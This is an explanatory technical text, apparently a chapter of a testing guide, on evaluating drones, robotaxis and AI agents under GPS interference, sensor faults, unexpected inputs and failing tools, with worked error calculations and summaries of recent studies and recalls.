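People report only a small part of what aircraft record. The IATA reports were 0.77 per 1,000 flights, while automatic records for 2023 and 2024 show 40 to 56 losses per 1,000. Not every loss is due to interference, but a gap this large is a good reason to log such events automatically. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boeing monitor that records the symptoms of interference and the aircraft's location. A drone operator could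 record the same data and replay it in tests.

Figures for how far false GPS signals reach airliners are a poor guide to the risk for a low-flying drone, because the signals travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the Earth limits their reach. Lithuanian officials say that false signals from Russia's Kaliningrad region can reach 450 km, according to nra.lv's *Krievija var viltot GPS signālus dziļāk Eiropā, nekā domāts* (2026). A transmitter near the ground can reach an airliner flying at 11 km from about 430 km away, but a drone at 100 metres from only about 40 km. Low-flying drones are still exposed to nearby transmitters, including any on ships. Euronews' *GPS-Ausfall über Polen* (2026) reported that the August outages affected drones, ships and phones.

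### How quickly the error grows

When GPS stops, the vehicle has to rely on its other sensors, and its position estimate begins to drift. Suppose an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high and nothing corrects it. The error in position is:

error = ½ × bias × time² = ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after 60 seconds

A car that measures distance with its wheels builds up error as it travels. At 15 m/s it covers 900 metres in a minute, so a 1% error puts its distance estimate off by 9 metres.

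| Time without GPS | Accelerometer, 0.01 m/s² bias | Wheels, 1% error at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 30 seconds | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 60 seconds | 18 m | 9 m |
| 2 minutes | 72 m | 18 m |
| 30 minutes | 16 km | 270 m |

The accelerometer is better for the first half-minute and much worse afterwards, because its error grows with the square of time. A ten-second test would give a misleadingly good result. If a drone can tolerate an error of 10 metres, this accelerometer alone is adequate for about 45 seconds.

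A bias of 0.01 m/s² is only about a thousandth of gravity. The software makes an error of the same size if its estimate of the drone's tilt is wrong by 0.06 degrees, because it then subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction. For the car, a heading error of one degree over 900 metres puts it 16 metres to one side, which is more than the 9-metre error in distance.

The filter can estimate and remove much of the bias while GPS is working. It has had little time to do so just after the vehicle starts, so testers should include a loss of GPS in the first minute.

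Drift also limits how well other sensors can help detect a false signal. In this example, the position estimated from the wheels drifts at 0.15 m/s, or 9 metres in a minute. A false position that moves away from the true one at 0.5 m/s is 30 metres off after a minute, far more than wheel drift can explain. At 0.1 m/s it is only 6 metres off, which wheel drift could explain, so the wheel data cannot show that the signal is false. Testers should try several speeds and report the slowest at which the software detects the false signal.

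### Running a GPS test

The cheapest method is to replay a recording of a real trip. The team records all the sensors, then removes or alters the GPS readings before they reach the software, keeping the originals to check the software's position estimates. The same ten-minute recording can be used for hundreds of tests, each with the fault starting at a different second. But in a recorded drone flight, the software's commands can't change the drone's course, so replay measures the position error but doesn't show how the drone would have flown as a result.

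A signal simulator generates artificial satellite signals and feeds them to the real receiver through a cable. This tests how the receiver itself behaves when signals weaken or false signals take over, which replaying its recorded output cannot do. If the team connects the simulator to a flight simulation, the signals can also change as the drone turns and climbs.

Live interference tests the antenna, receiver and vehicle together. Jamming can affect everyone nearby, so a team needs permission from the radio and aviation authorities, and usually a remote test range. Jamming can cause problems for others even when it is announced in advance. On 14 May 2026, military jamming disrupted the GPS of a medical plane in New Mexico, which then crashed into a mountainside, killing all four people on board. ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026)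 reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration had warned pilots in advance and that three other planes had GPS problems. An air traffic controller had the jamming stopped. The pilots then said they could see the airport, so controllers let the jamming resume shortly before the crash.

Investigators have not determined the cause, and a retired airline pilot told the Associated Press that losing GPS should not by itself lead to the loss of an aircraft. Still, a trial plan should name someone who can stop the transmitter immediately, and should require it to stay off until every affected aircraft has landed.

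Whether a test finds a failure can depend on when the fault starts. A drone hovering over an empty field may lose GPS harmlessly, while the same loss during a turn beside a building could cause a crash. In simulation, a team can fly the same ten-minute route 120 times for each type of fault, starting the fault five seconds later on each run. It can then repeat the few worst cases with a real drone and a safety pilot. The team should also vary the length of the loss and make the signal cut in and out, since each brief return may reset the timer meant to trigger the fallback.

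### What to measure

The team should record four things in each run. The limits below are examples for a delivery drone that can tolerate an error of 10 metres.

| Measurement | Example of a pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | Flags a lost signal within 2 seconds, and a false one before the error reaches 10 metres |
| Growth of error | Stays within 10 metres for 60 seconds |
| Action taken | Starts the planned fallback in all 100 runs |
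| Recovery | Returns to GPS without a sudden turn, after checking that the signal is genuine |

A team that is jamming GPS cannot also use it to measure the drone's position error, so it needs another reference, such as a laser tracker on the ground or markers at surveyed points. The team should also count false alarms on normal flights, because a drone that often reports a lost signal by mistake would seldom finish a delivery.

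The test should continue after the GPS signal comes back. IATA found, in a sample of about 370,000 flights, that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. The drone can also mishandle a good signal. If its position estimate has drifted by 18 metres and the software corrects this in one step, the drone may swerve to get back on course. Under the 10-metre rejection rule described above, the software would instead discard the correct GPS reading and keep its wrong estimate.

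### GPS as a clock

A system can depend on GPS without using it to navigate, because many systems set their clocks by the precise time that satellite signals provide. For example, IATA says the data link that carries text messages between pilots and air traffic controllers uses GPS time.

In a car, the camera and lidar may be connected to separate computers. If the two clocks drift apart by 20 parts per million, their timestamps differ by 72 milliseconds after an hour without GPS to synchronise them. At 15 m/s the car travels about 1.1 metres in those 72 milliseconds, so the software may place the same cyclist in two positions.

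The return of GPS can be worse than its loss, because it may move a clock suddenly. Some clock jumps crashed software in tests by Koopman and Wagner. A forward jump of one second would also make every waiting sensor reading look a second old, and software that correctly rejects old data would then reject the readings from all its sensors at once.

A team can find most of this dependence with three tests. It can start the vehicle with the GPS antenna disconnected, so that the clock never receives the right time. It can run the vehicle for several hours without GPS. It can also restore the signal while the vehicle is moving and check for a jump in the timestamps.

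### Navigating by camera

Several recent systems replace GPS with map matching. In *NGPS*, Sharma (2026) tested a drone that compares images from a downward-facing camera with satellite images. One learned component picks out distinctive points in both images, and another matches them. Hand-written geometry code converts the matches into a position once or twice a second, and a Kalman filter combines that position with camera motion and inertial readings.

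The drone made five flights totaling 47 minutes. The table gives its typical position error (the root mean square) with and without the satellite images.

| Flight | Height | Camera motion and inertial sensors only | With satellite images | Share of matches that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City rooftops | 100 m | 8.14 m | 1.82 m | 92.4% |
| Suburb | 80 m | 9.67 m | 1.94 m | 90.8% |
| Farmland | 60 m | 15.32 m | 2.73 m | 83.6% |
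| Mixed terrain | 100 m | 8.89 m | 2.06 m | 89.7% |
| City and mixed | 150 m | 11.23 m | 6.04 m | 78.3% |
| **Overall** | | **10.37 m** | **2.94 m** | **87.0%** |

The improvement is large on every flight, but the drone did much worse at 150 metres, which the overall figure does not show. The results also depended on the confidence threshold for accepting a pair of points. The chosen value, 0.5, gave the lowest error. At 0.3, 96.8% of matches succeeded, but the error rose to 3.74 metres because the software accepted more wrong pairs. At 0.7, only 63.1% succeeded and the error was 4.87 metres.

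These flights measured the accuracy of the replacement, with a precise GPS receiver as the reference. They did not test whether the drone notices jamming or switches over in time. The drone flew slowly, at 2 to 4 m/s. Sharma reports that the method needs a height of at least about 40 metres and reasonably current satellite images.

The software looks for a match in a patch of the satellite image about 90 metres across. If the position estimate is wrong by more than about 45 metres, the drone's true position lies outside the patch, and Sharma acknowledges that large jumps in position are hard to recover from. A tester should start some runs with position errors of 20, 40 and 60 metres. Other runs should supply a satellite image of the wrong field, since a matcher that accepts it would produce plausible but false positions.

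Lower flight needs different methods. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a drone that flew below 25 metres and matched the shape of the ground and buildings, measured by lidar, to stored height data. In a German competition, SPRIN-D, the drone was the only entry to fly on a kilometre scale in adverse conditions. Because the organisers set those conditions, the result is more convincing than one from a test the developers designed themselves. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) describes a method that matches buildings in the camera's view to their outlines on a map. Outlines should change less with the seasons than photographs do, but they are little help over open fields.

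### Faults in cameras, lidar and radar

The four types of GPS fault have close equivalents in other sensors. A blocked lens loses part of the picture, and a frozen camera keeps sending a plausible but false one. A lidar misaligned by one degree places a pedestrian 50 metres away about 0.9 metres to the side of their true position, which may be enough to confuse the pavement with the road. When a frame arrives 200 milliseconds late, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s has travelled another three metres.

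Testers can cover measured parts of a lens with film, rotate the lidar data by known angles, and hold frames back. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) combined several faults in a simulated race car, delaying lidar scans by 200 milliseconds, dropping 30% of them, and repeating the last valid scan in their place. Repeated scans are a useful test because data keep arriving at the normal rate, so software that checks only for missing messages would not detect the fault.

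*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides a free toolkit with 94 fault routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each routine has four levels of severity. The toolkit labels every altered frame, so a team can check whether its fault detector raised the alarm at the right time. Because the toolkit alters recordings, it cannot show what the car would do next, a limitation it shares with GPS replay.

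In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) measured how losing camera frames affects driving. They ran driving software on the kind of small computer a vehicle might carry, connected it to a simulator, and dropped some of the frames. The table gives the share of successful runs for a system with separate perception, planning and control.

| Frames dropped | Following a vehicle | Sharp turn | Overtaking |
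|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

The cameras took ten pictures a second, so a 10% loss meant losing about one picture a second. This loss had little effect on following another vehicle, but almost half of the overtaking attempts failed. A team that tested its cameras only while following traffic would wrongly conclude that the loss was tolerable.

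The researchers also trained a language model to write such tests, which cut the estimated preparation time for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. The three manoeuvres ranked in the same order of difficulty in the generated tests as in those that people had prepared, but overtaking at the highest loss succeeded in 62.3% of runs in the generated tests, compared with 54.6% in the others. Generated tests are therefore useful for finding weak points, but a team should confirm the failure rates with its own tests.

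Testers can also bypass the sensors and corrupt the description of the scene that perception passes to planning. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) did this in 9,661 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights, and compared them with 8,695 normal crossings. Missed vehicles, blind regions, nonexistent objects, delays and a drift in angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A drift in a straight line reduced the distance to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. This method works with any combination of sensors and shows which errors the planner can least tolerate, but not how often a dirty lens or a loose lidar would cause them.

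### One cause, several failed sensors

Spare sensors help less if one event can disable them all. Suppose a camera and a lidar each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If 5% of each sensor's failures came from a shared cause, such as a power supply fault, both would fail about once in 200,000 hours, or 500 times as often.

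According to IATA, GPS interference can disable an airliner's position display, terrain warning and position broadcast to other aircraft all at once. Receivers for other satellite systems help if one satellite system has a fault, but a jammer that covers a wide range of frequencies can block them all. A single mechanical fault can also corrupt several measurements. The worn motor suspected in the Durham light show may have done this, with its vibration corrupting both position and height data.

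To look for shared causes of failure, a team can list everything that two or more sensors depend on, including fuses, cables, clocks, brackets, cooling and software drivers. It then disables each item in turn, after writing down which sensors it expects to lose, and records which ones stop or give bad readings. If removing one fuse was supposed to disable only the front camera but also stops the lidar, the wiring diagram or the safety analysis is wrong, and the team should correct it before relying on the lidar as a backup.

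## Testing with inputs nobody planned for

Even when every sensor works, a robotaxi can meet a situation its developers never considered. One program may send another a corrupted message, a horse may wander onto a motorway, or traffic cones may close a lane in an unusual way. Testers need ways to produce such inputs without first thinking of each one. They also need an estimate of how much they have missed so far.

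### Four kinds of unexpected input

| Kind | Example for a robotaxi | Main ways to find failures |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed data | A lidar message that ends halfway through | Fuzzing |
| Out-of-range values | A pedestrian moving at 900 km/h | Fuzzing, boundary values |
| Unfamiliar objects | A horse on a motorway | Field logs, pictures of objects left out of training |
| Familiar things in a new combination | Cones that close a lane beside fast traffic | Search in simulation, field logs |

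A hand-written check can catch many inputs of the first two kinds, for example by rejecting any pedestrian speed above 50 km/h. It cannot catch the other two, because a sharp picture of a horse is valid data. New combinations are especially hard to detect, since each object in the scene may closely resemble the training data.

Waymo's recall of June 2026 seems to be a case of this last kind. The company had offered highway rides only since November 2025, according to EVwire. In six events on 11 and 19 April, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars,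 according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). None of these events caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

According to Waymo's report, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car with the second problem could detect every cone and still drive between them. It would pass a test of cone detection, so the pass criterion also has to cover where the car goes.

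The measures that followed the April events did not prevent the May ones, in which the cars entered by a different route. After finding a failure like this, a team should vary the route into the construction zone, the spacing of the cones, the light and the surrounding traffic. Waymo's remedy included better recognition of construction zones and a rule that the car slows down when it detects it may be in one, which can help even when recognition is uncertain. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

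A test can also miss a fault by ending too soon, as an earlier Waymo recall shows. Some cars stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, then set off again before the lights were off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), so they would have passed a test that ended when they stopped.

### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs. The fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, changes some of their bytes or values, and runs the program on each result. Many fuzzers keep any input that makes the program run new code, then alter it further. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, explains that the tester does not have to specify the correct output. The fuzzer looks for crashes, timeouts and memory errors, which avoids much of the oracle problem.

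The messages between a robotaxi's programs are a good place to start testing. Autoware, an open-source driving system, consists of separate programs that exchange messages at every stage from sensing to control. Malformed, delayed or missing messages may affect how the car drives, according to *LLMSec-AV* (2026). The study counts a suspected weakness as confirmed only when fuzzing produces a fault that an error-checking tool can trace to it. It leaves the others unresolved, because the fuzzer may have run out of time before triggering a fault.

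Tests can look for useful signals other than crashes. The survey describes RVFuzzer, which alters a robotic vehicle's control settings and looks for unstable motion. Another method feeds the robot false distance readings that are plausible for its surroundings and would pass a simple range check.

*STADS* (2018) reports a week-long run of a fuzzer called AFL on a widely used library for reading JPEG images. AFL generated 973 million inputs and found 5,392 different paths through the code, but no crashes. It found nearly 5,000 of those paths in the first 12 hours and only about 450 in the rest of the week. Fuzzing this library is a sensible precaution for a system that reads JPEG files, but it doesn't test whether the system recognises a horse. Random changes to a street photograph will almost never produce a picture of one.

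### Changing the input without changing the answer

As a way around the oracle problem, metamorphic testing relies on a *metamorphic relation*, which is the effect that a given change to the input should have on the output. Often the answer should stay the same. In other cases it should move in a known direction. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes relations of both types:

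- If a pedestrian appears at the roadside, the car should slow down.
- If day changes to night, the car should slow down.
- If a car is steering around an obstacle and other road users appear, its steering should not change.

The tester runs the original and altered scenes and compares the results, so nobody has to label the correct steering angle for the altered scenes. If 30 of 1,000 altered scenes break the relation, the violation rate is 3%.

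However, the relation may be wrong. In the third example, a car may have a good reason to steer differently if one of the new road users is a cyclist beside it. *AutoMT* (2025) takes its relations from traffic rules, and its researchers asked three specialists to check whether each relation agreed with its rule. Even when the relation is correct, the test misses consistent errors, such as when the detector overlooks the same pedestrian in both pictures.

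Testers can combine several changes to an input and use a search to find the combinations that cause failures. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) compared this approach with random testing on models that interpret both pictures and text. The search found more violations while making fewer changes to each picture, which makes a failure easier to explain. For one model, CLIP, resizing the picture and adjusting its contrast together accounted for more than a fifth of the violations at two of the three thresholds. Another model, BLIP, was more sensitive to single geometric changes. A team that changes its model should therefore repeat the search, because different changes may cause failures in the new model.

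### Easy questions in four versions

Language models can also answer one version of a question correctly and another version incorrectly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that need the same skill but may have a different correct answer.

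Each model answered every question six times. From these results, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would be right on one try, and the chance that it would be right on all 16 answers in a family, with four tries at each of the four versions. The second measure extends pass^k from one task to a group of similar ones. These are the five best models:

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
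|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| **Average** | **96.9%** | **85.8%** |

A model's score inevitably falls somewhat when it has to be right 16 times. If each answer had an independent 96.9% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only about 60% of the time. The real figure is higher because the wrong answers cluster on a few questions. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants produced only 11 in total. A tester who tried only those three would have thought the skill was fairly reliable, and comparing one model with another would often not have revealed the problem either.

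In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar question than the one it had received, or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. Visual errors were much more common, at 73%, and more reasoning did little to fix them. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort rose from low to high, its score for whole families rose by 42.4 points in mathematics and symbol handling, but by only 3.1 points in vision.

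The 86% figure is not a success rate for everyday use, because the benchmark includes only questions and variants that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered wrongly. Four people tried each original question without a calculator or other software, and on the questions in the final set they were right 90.8% of the time. They did not attempt the variants or repeat their answers, so nobody knows how people would score on the stricter measure. The benchmark shows that a high score on one try can hide failures on very similar questions. A team can apply the same method to its own product by writing three variants of each test question and reporting both scores.

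### Searching for failures in a simulator

Random testing wastes most of its time on uneventful drives. A *search-based* test scores each simulated run by how close it came to failure, then focuses further testing on the runs that came closest.

Suppose a simulated car approaches a parked van, and a pedestrian steps out from behind it. The testing software scores each run by the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. It first tries several starting times and walking speeds, which leave gaps of 9, 4 and 1.5 metres. It then makes small changes to the third scenario, such as a slightly later start or a wetter road, and keeps those that reduce the gap. After a few rounds, it may find a collision that would have taken thousands of random runs to find.

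*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents Foresee, a tool that looks for near misses in the CARLA simulator and then tests small variations on each one. Foresee found 128.7% more failures than random testing and was 2.49 times as fast.

If a search finds 50 collisions in 1,000 runs, that does not mean the car will crash on 5% of its trips, because the search is designed to find the worst cases. The team has to estimate separately how often each scenario occurs on the road. It should also discard impossible scenarios, such as one in which a pedestrian accelerates faster than any person can.

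Simulators can also give different results for the same scenario. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which one-third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes such differences in a mobile robot partly to message delays and variation in its neural network's running time. A search can therefore abandon a dangerous scenario after one run that happens to end safely. Repeating each near miss 20 times and reporting the number of collisions, such as 13 in 20 runs, is more informative than a single pass or fail.

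### Finding tests in field logs

Self-driving cars on the road encounter combinations of conditions that no tester would invent. The cars record far more than people can watch, so the team uses filters to pick out moments that may be interesting, based on signs such as hard braking, a call for remote help, or conflicting camera and lidar readings. People review these moments and group similar ones. The team then recreates a few from each group in a simulator and varies them.

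*Txt2Sce* (2025) turned written reports into simulated scenarios, varied them and used them to test Autoware. Ordinary objects in an unusual arrangement or order caused two failures. In one set of variations, Autoware started in the wrong lane but facing its own direction of travel, and a mismatch between its overall route and its immediate path left it in an endless loop. In other tests, adding vehicles lengthened the startup, so the destination sometimes arrived after the control programs had started, and they then waited forever.

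Filters miss some failures because they depend on the car showing some sign of difficulty. A car that fails to recognise a closed ramp may drive on without braking hard or asking for help. To find such cases, a team can compare its cars' routes with outside records, such as a road authority's list of closures. It can also review a random sample of uneventful trips.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

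An *out-of-distribution detector* gives each input a score that estimates how different it is from the training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some detectors use the main model's confidence, on the assumption that it will be lower for strange inputs. Others compare the model's internal response to the new input with its responses to training examples.

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms. Several measures describe this trade-off.

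| Measure | What it means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Share of unfamiliar inputs that cause an alarm | False alarms |
| False-positive rate | Share of familiar inputs that cause an alarm | Missed inputs |
| AUROC | Chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one | How well the chosen threshold works |
| FPR95 | False-positive rate when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs | How rare unfamiliar inputs are |
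| Precision | Share of alarms that are correct | Missed inputs |
| Detection delay | Time between the start of the problem and the alarm | False alarms at other times |

AUROC is the most common headline figure. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. The interpretation in the table comes from *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), which counts a tie as half. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too good when unfamiliar inputs are rare, as they usually are on the road.

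The measures can also rank detectors differently. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tested detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, found that some separated normal from abnormal moments well but were slow to cross their alarm threshold. A robotaxi travelling at 15 m/s covers 30 metres during a two-second delay. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the usual scores, AUROC and FPR95, also do not reveal when an object detector has ignored the unknown objects in a picture.

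The choice of test pictures matters just as much. Telling street scenes from photographs of food is easy for a detector but little help on a road. A harder and more useful test is to leave one kind of road user, such as horses, out of the training data and then check whether the detector flags pictures of them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. The detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and gives a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones. In a million frames, the results would be:

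| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **10,094** |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 106. This detector would still look excellent in a benchmark, with an AUROC of about 0.97 or higher. At ten frames a second, it would cause about 360 false alarms an hour. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be correct.

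Real detectors can do much worse. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. At a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the abnormal frames, the median was 31,931 false alarms an hour. The video had ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, so the detectors raised alarms on most normal frames. Even when the training and test videos came from the same collection, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour.

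One remedy is to require several alarms in a row. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause several. Three in a row will therefore probably occur more often than once in a million sets of three frames, the rate expected if false alarms were independent. The team has to measure the false-alarm rate for whole events on real recordings.

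The right threshold also depends on what an alarm does. A car that made an emergency stop 360 times an hour would be useless and dangerous, but the same detector could be very helpful for choosing recordings to review. It would cut a million frames to about 10,000 and keep 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. Between these extremes, an alarm could make the car slow down a little or rely less on its camera. Lohn suggests that a car could switch from its imaging system to lidar or radar when the imaging system is probably unreliable, but notes that the car would then depend on fewer parts. Lohn also points out that detecting an unfamiliar input does little to predict how the system will then behave. A team therefore needs to test the whole car's response as well as the detector.

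### Can anyone test for the unknown?

Nobody can write a test by hand for a situation that nobody has imagined, but fuzzers and simulator searches produce situations that no person chose, and field logs contain events that surprised everyone. A team can also test how a system responds to unfamiliar inputs in general. If a self-driving car slows down for a horse when its training data contained no horses, that is some evidence that it would slow down for a camel, but only weak evidence that it would slow down for a fallen power cable.

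A stronger version of the objection concerns cost. Unusual events often have a *heavy tail*, meaning there are many kinds, each very rare, that together are common enough to matter. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that in that case, finding enough of the unknown hazards may be economically infeasible, even if the car handles every known one.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard that a car cannot handle, and each occurs once in 10 million km. The car would meet one of them about every 10,000 km. In a million km of testing, the team would see about 100 hazards of about 95 different kinds. Fixing all 95 perfectly would reduce the rate of hazards the car cannot handle by less than 10%.

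This is a good argument against relying only on a list of fixed problems. The testing is still useful because the same log can also show the team that it hasn't yet found most of the hazards.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

The *Good–Turing estimate* does this by counting the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once. It goes back to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The formula is:

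chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total events

Suppose a robotaxi company has logged 2,000 unusual events, and 40 kinds of event appear only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is 40 ÷ 2,000 = 2%. This works because each of those 40 events is the only one of its kind in the log, so it would have been new if it had come last.

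In the heavy-tail example, about 90 of the 100 hazards would be the only ones of their kind, so the estimate would be about 90%, close to the true figure.

The same estimate can help a team decide when to stop fuzzing. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the JPEG test in *STADS* had 447 paths that exactly one input had reached, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, it was less than 1 in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if a test has found no errors, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one. But it covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. AFL also chooses new inputs partly based on earlier ones, so its sample is not truly random. In tests on six programs, the resulting bias shrank as the number of inputs grew.

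For a log of road events, the estimate depends on several assumptions.

Events in the log are not always independent. One storm can produce 30 flooded roads in a day. The team learns much less from these than from 30 events on different days, and they make the log look more complete than it is.

The log is large enough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a worst-case squared error of about 0.62 divided by the number of events, which for 2,000 events is a typical error of up to 1.8 percentage points. The error here is probably smaller, because the worst case arises when far more than 2% of events are new. If another 15 kinds had appeared exactly twice, a rough 95% range would be 1.2% to 2.8%.

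**The categories are sensible.** If the team records a mattress and a ladder on the road as separate kinds instead of grouping them as "debris", there will be more kinds seen once and a higher estimate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how large this effect can be with data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities by the tilt of the sensor and the strength of the movement gave 78 categories from the same recordings. With still finer categories, about 95% of the expected use fell into categories with fewer than five examples. A team should fix its categories before it counts, and separate events only when the car might need to respond differently.

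Estimates from a driving log assume that future driving resembles past driving, so a log from city streets gives no estimate for freeways. Waymo's April events happened about five months after it opened freeway rides to the public. A company that expands its operational design domain (ODD) should start a new count for the new conditions.

The method works least well for rare, severe events. Suppose one kind of dangerous event makes up 1 in 100,000 unusual events. A log of 2,000 unusual events would have about a 2% chance of containing it, and this kind of event would add only 0.001 percentage points to the true chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind. Yet a fleet that met a million unusual events a year would encounter it about ten times. The estimate also does not show whether the missing 2% consists of odd-looking trailers or collapsed bridges.

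Pal and colleagues propose giving more weight to categories with worse consequences. This works for dangers the team can name, but the team can't assign a weight to an event nobody has imagined. A partial solution is to count severe events separately. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 events were severe, and 12 of those were the only ones of their kind. The estimate for severe events would be 60%, compared with 2% for the whole log. With only 20 events, the typical error could be as large as 18 percentage points, but even an estimate of 40% would mean the team had seen too few of the dangerous kinds to rely on its list.

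## Testing AI agents when their tools fail

Many of an AI agent's unexpected inputs come from its own tools. When an agent books flights, the airline's search service may time out, a list of flights may arrive half complete, or a booking may go through but the confirmation may get lost. Testers can cause all of these faults on purpose. Deciding what the agent should do is harder, because retrying fixes some faults and makes others worse.

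### A layer between the agent and its tools

The usual method is to put a small program between the agent and its tools. The program receives every tool call and can pass it on, delay it, change the reply or return an error. Neither the agent nor the tools need to change. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCP-Injector, a program of this kind that can cause six faults. It is built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

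| Fault | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message in place of a result |
| Delayed response | The correct result, 30 seconds late |
| Silent drop | Nothing at all |
| Invalid output | A result of the wrong type, such as a number in place of text |
| Incorrect output | A normal-looking result with about a third of its words replaced |
| Minor mistake | A normal-looking result with small changes to a few words |

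The last two are *silent errors*, in which the tool returns a wrong result but the call appears to have succeeded. A GPS receiver fails in the same way when it reports a plausible but false position.

The faults should follow a repeatable schedule. If they are purely random, one agent may get harder faults than another, which would make the comparison unfair. MCP-Injector draws its faults from a random sequence that testers can replay. ToolMaze, a benchmark introduced in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), sets in advance which tool will fail in each task and exactly what it will return, so every model gets the same false reply.

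Testers also have to choose where to put the layer. Many products have ordinary code that retries a failed call before any error reaches the language model. Putting the layer between that code and the model tests how the model responds. If the layer instead sits between the code and the tools, the test measures the whole product, and most brief faults never reach the model. Both tests are useful, but their results are not comparable.

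### Permanent, transient and intermittent faults

A *transient* fault, such as a single timeout, soon goes away without repair. A *permanent* fault affects every call until somebody fixes the cause, such as an expired password. An *intermittent* fault comes and goes, often in bursts.

An agent often cannot tell from one error message which kind of failure has occurred. A sensible policy is to retry a few times, then switch to another tool if one is available, and otherwise stop and tell the user. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found that agents mostly retried without moving on to the later steps. After the first failed call, they called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and gave up immediately in fewer than 12%. Hints about how to recover helped a lot, which suggests that the agents' main weakness was working out what had gone wrong.

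A good test set includes tasks where a retry works, where only another tool works, and where nothing works. *Bench2Robust* (2026) adds all three kinds to existing benchmarks. It tested seven models on ten groups of tasks, and scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task group, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The testers decide whether a retry can succeed, so an agent cannot pass just because a random fault cleared.

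### Success on every run

Agents' results can vary between runs with or without faults, so these tests also use pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. If the runs are independent and each has a chance p of success, then:

pass^k = p^k

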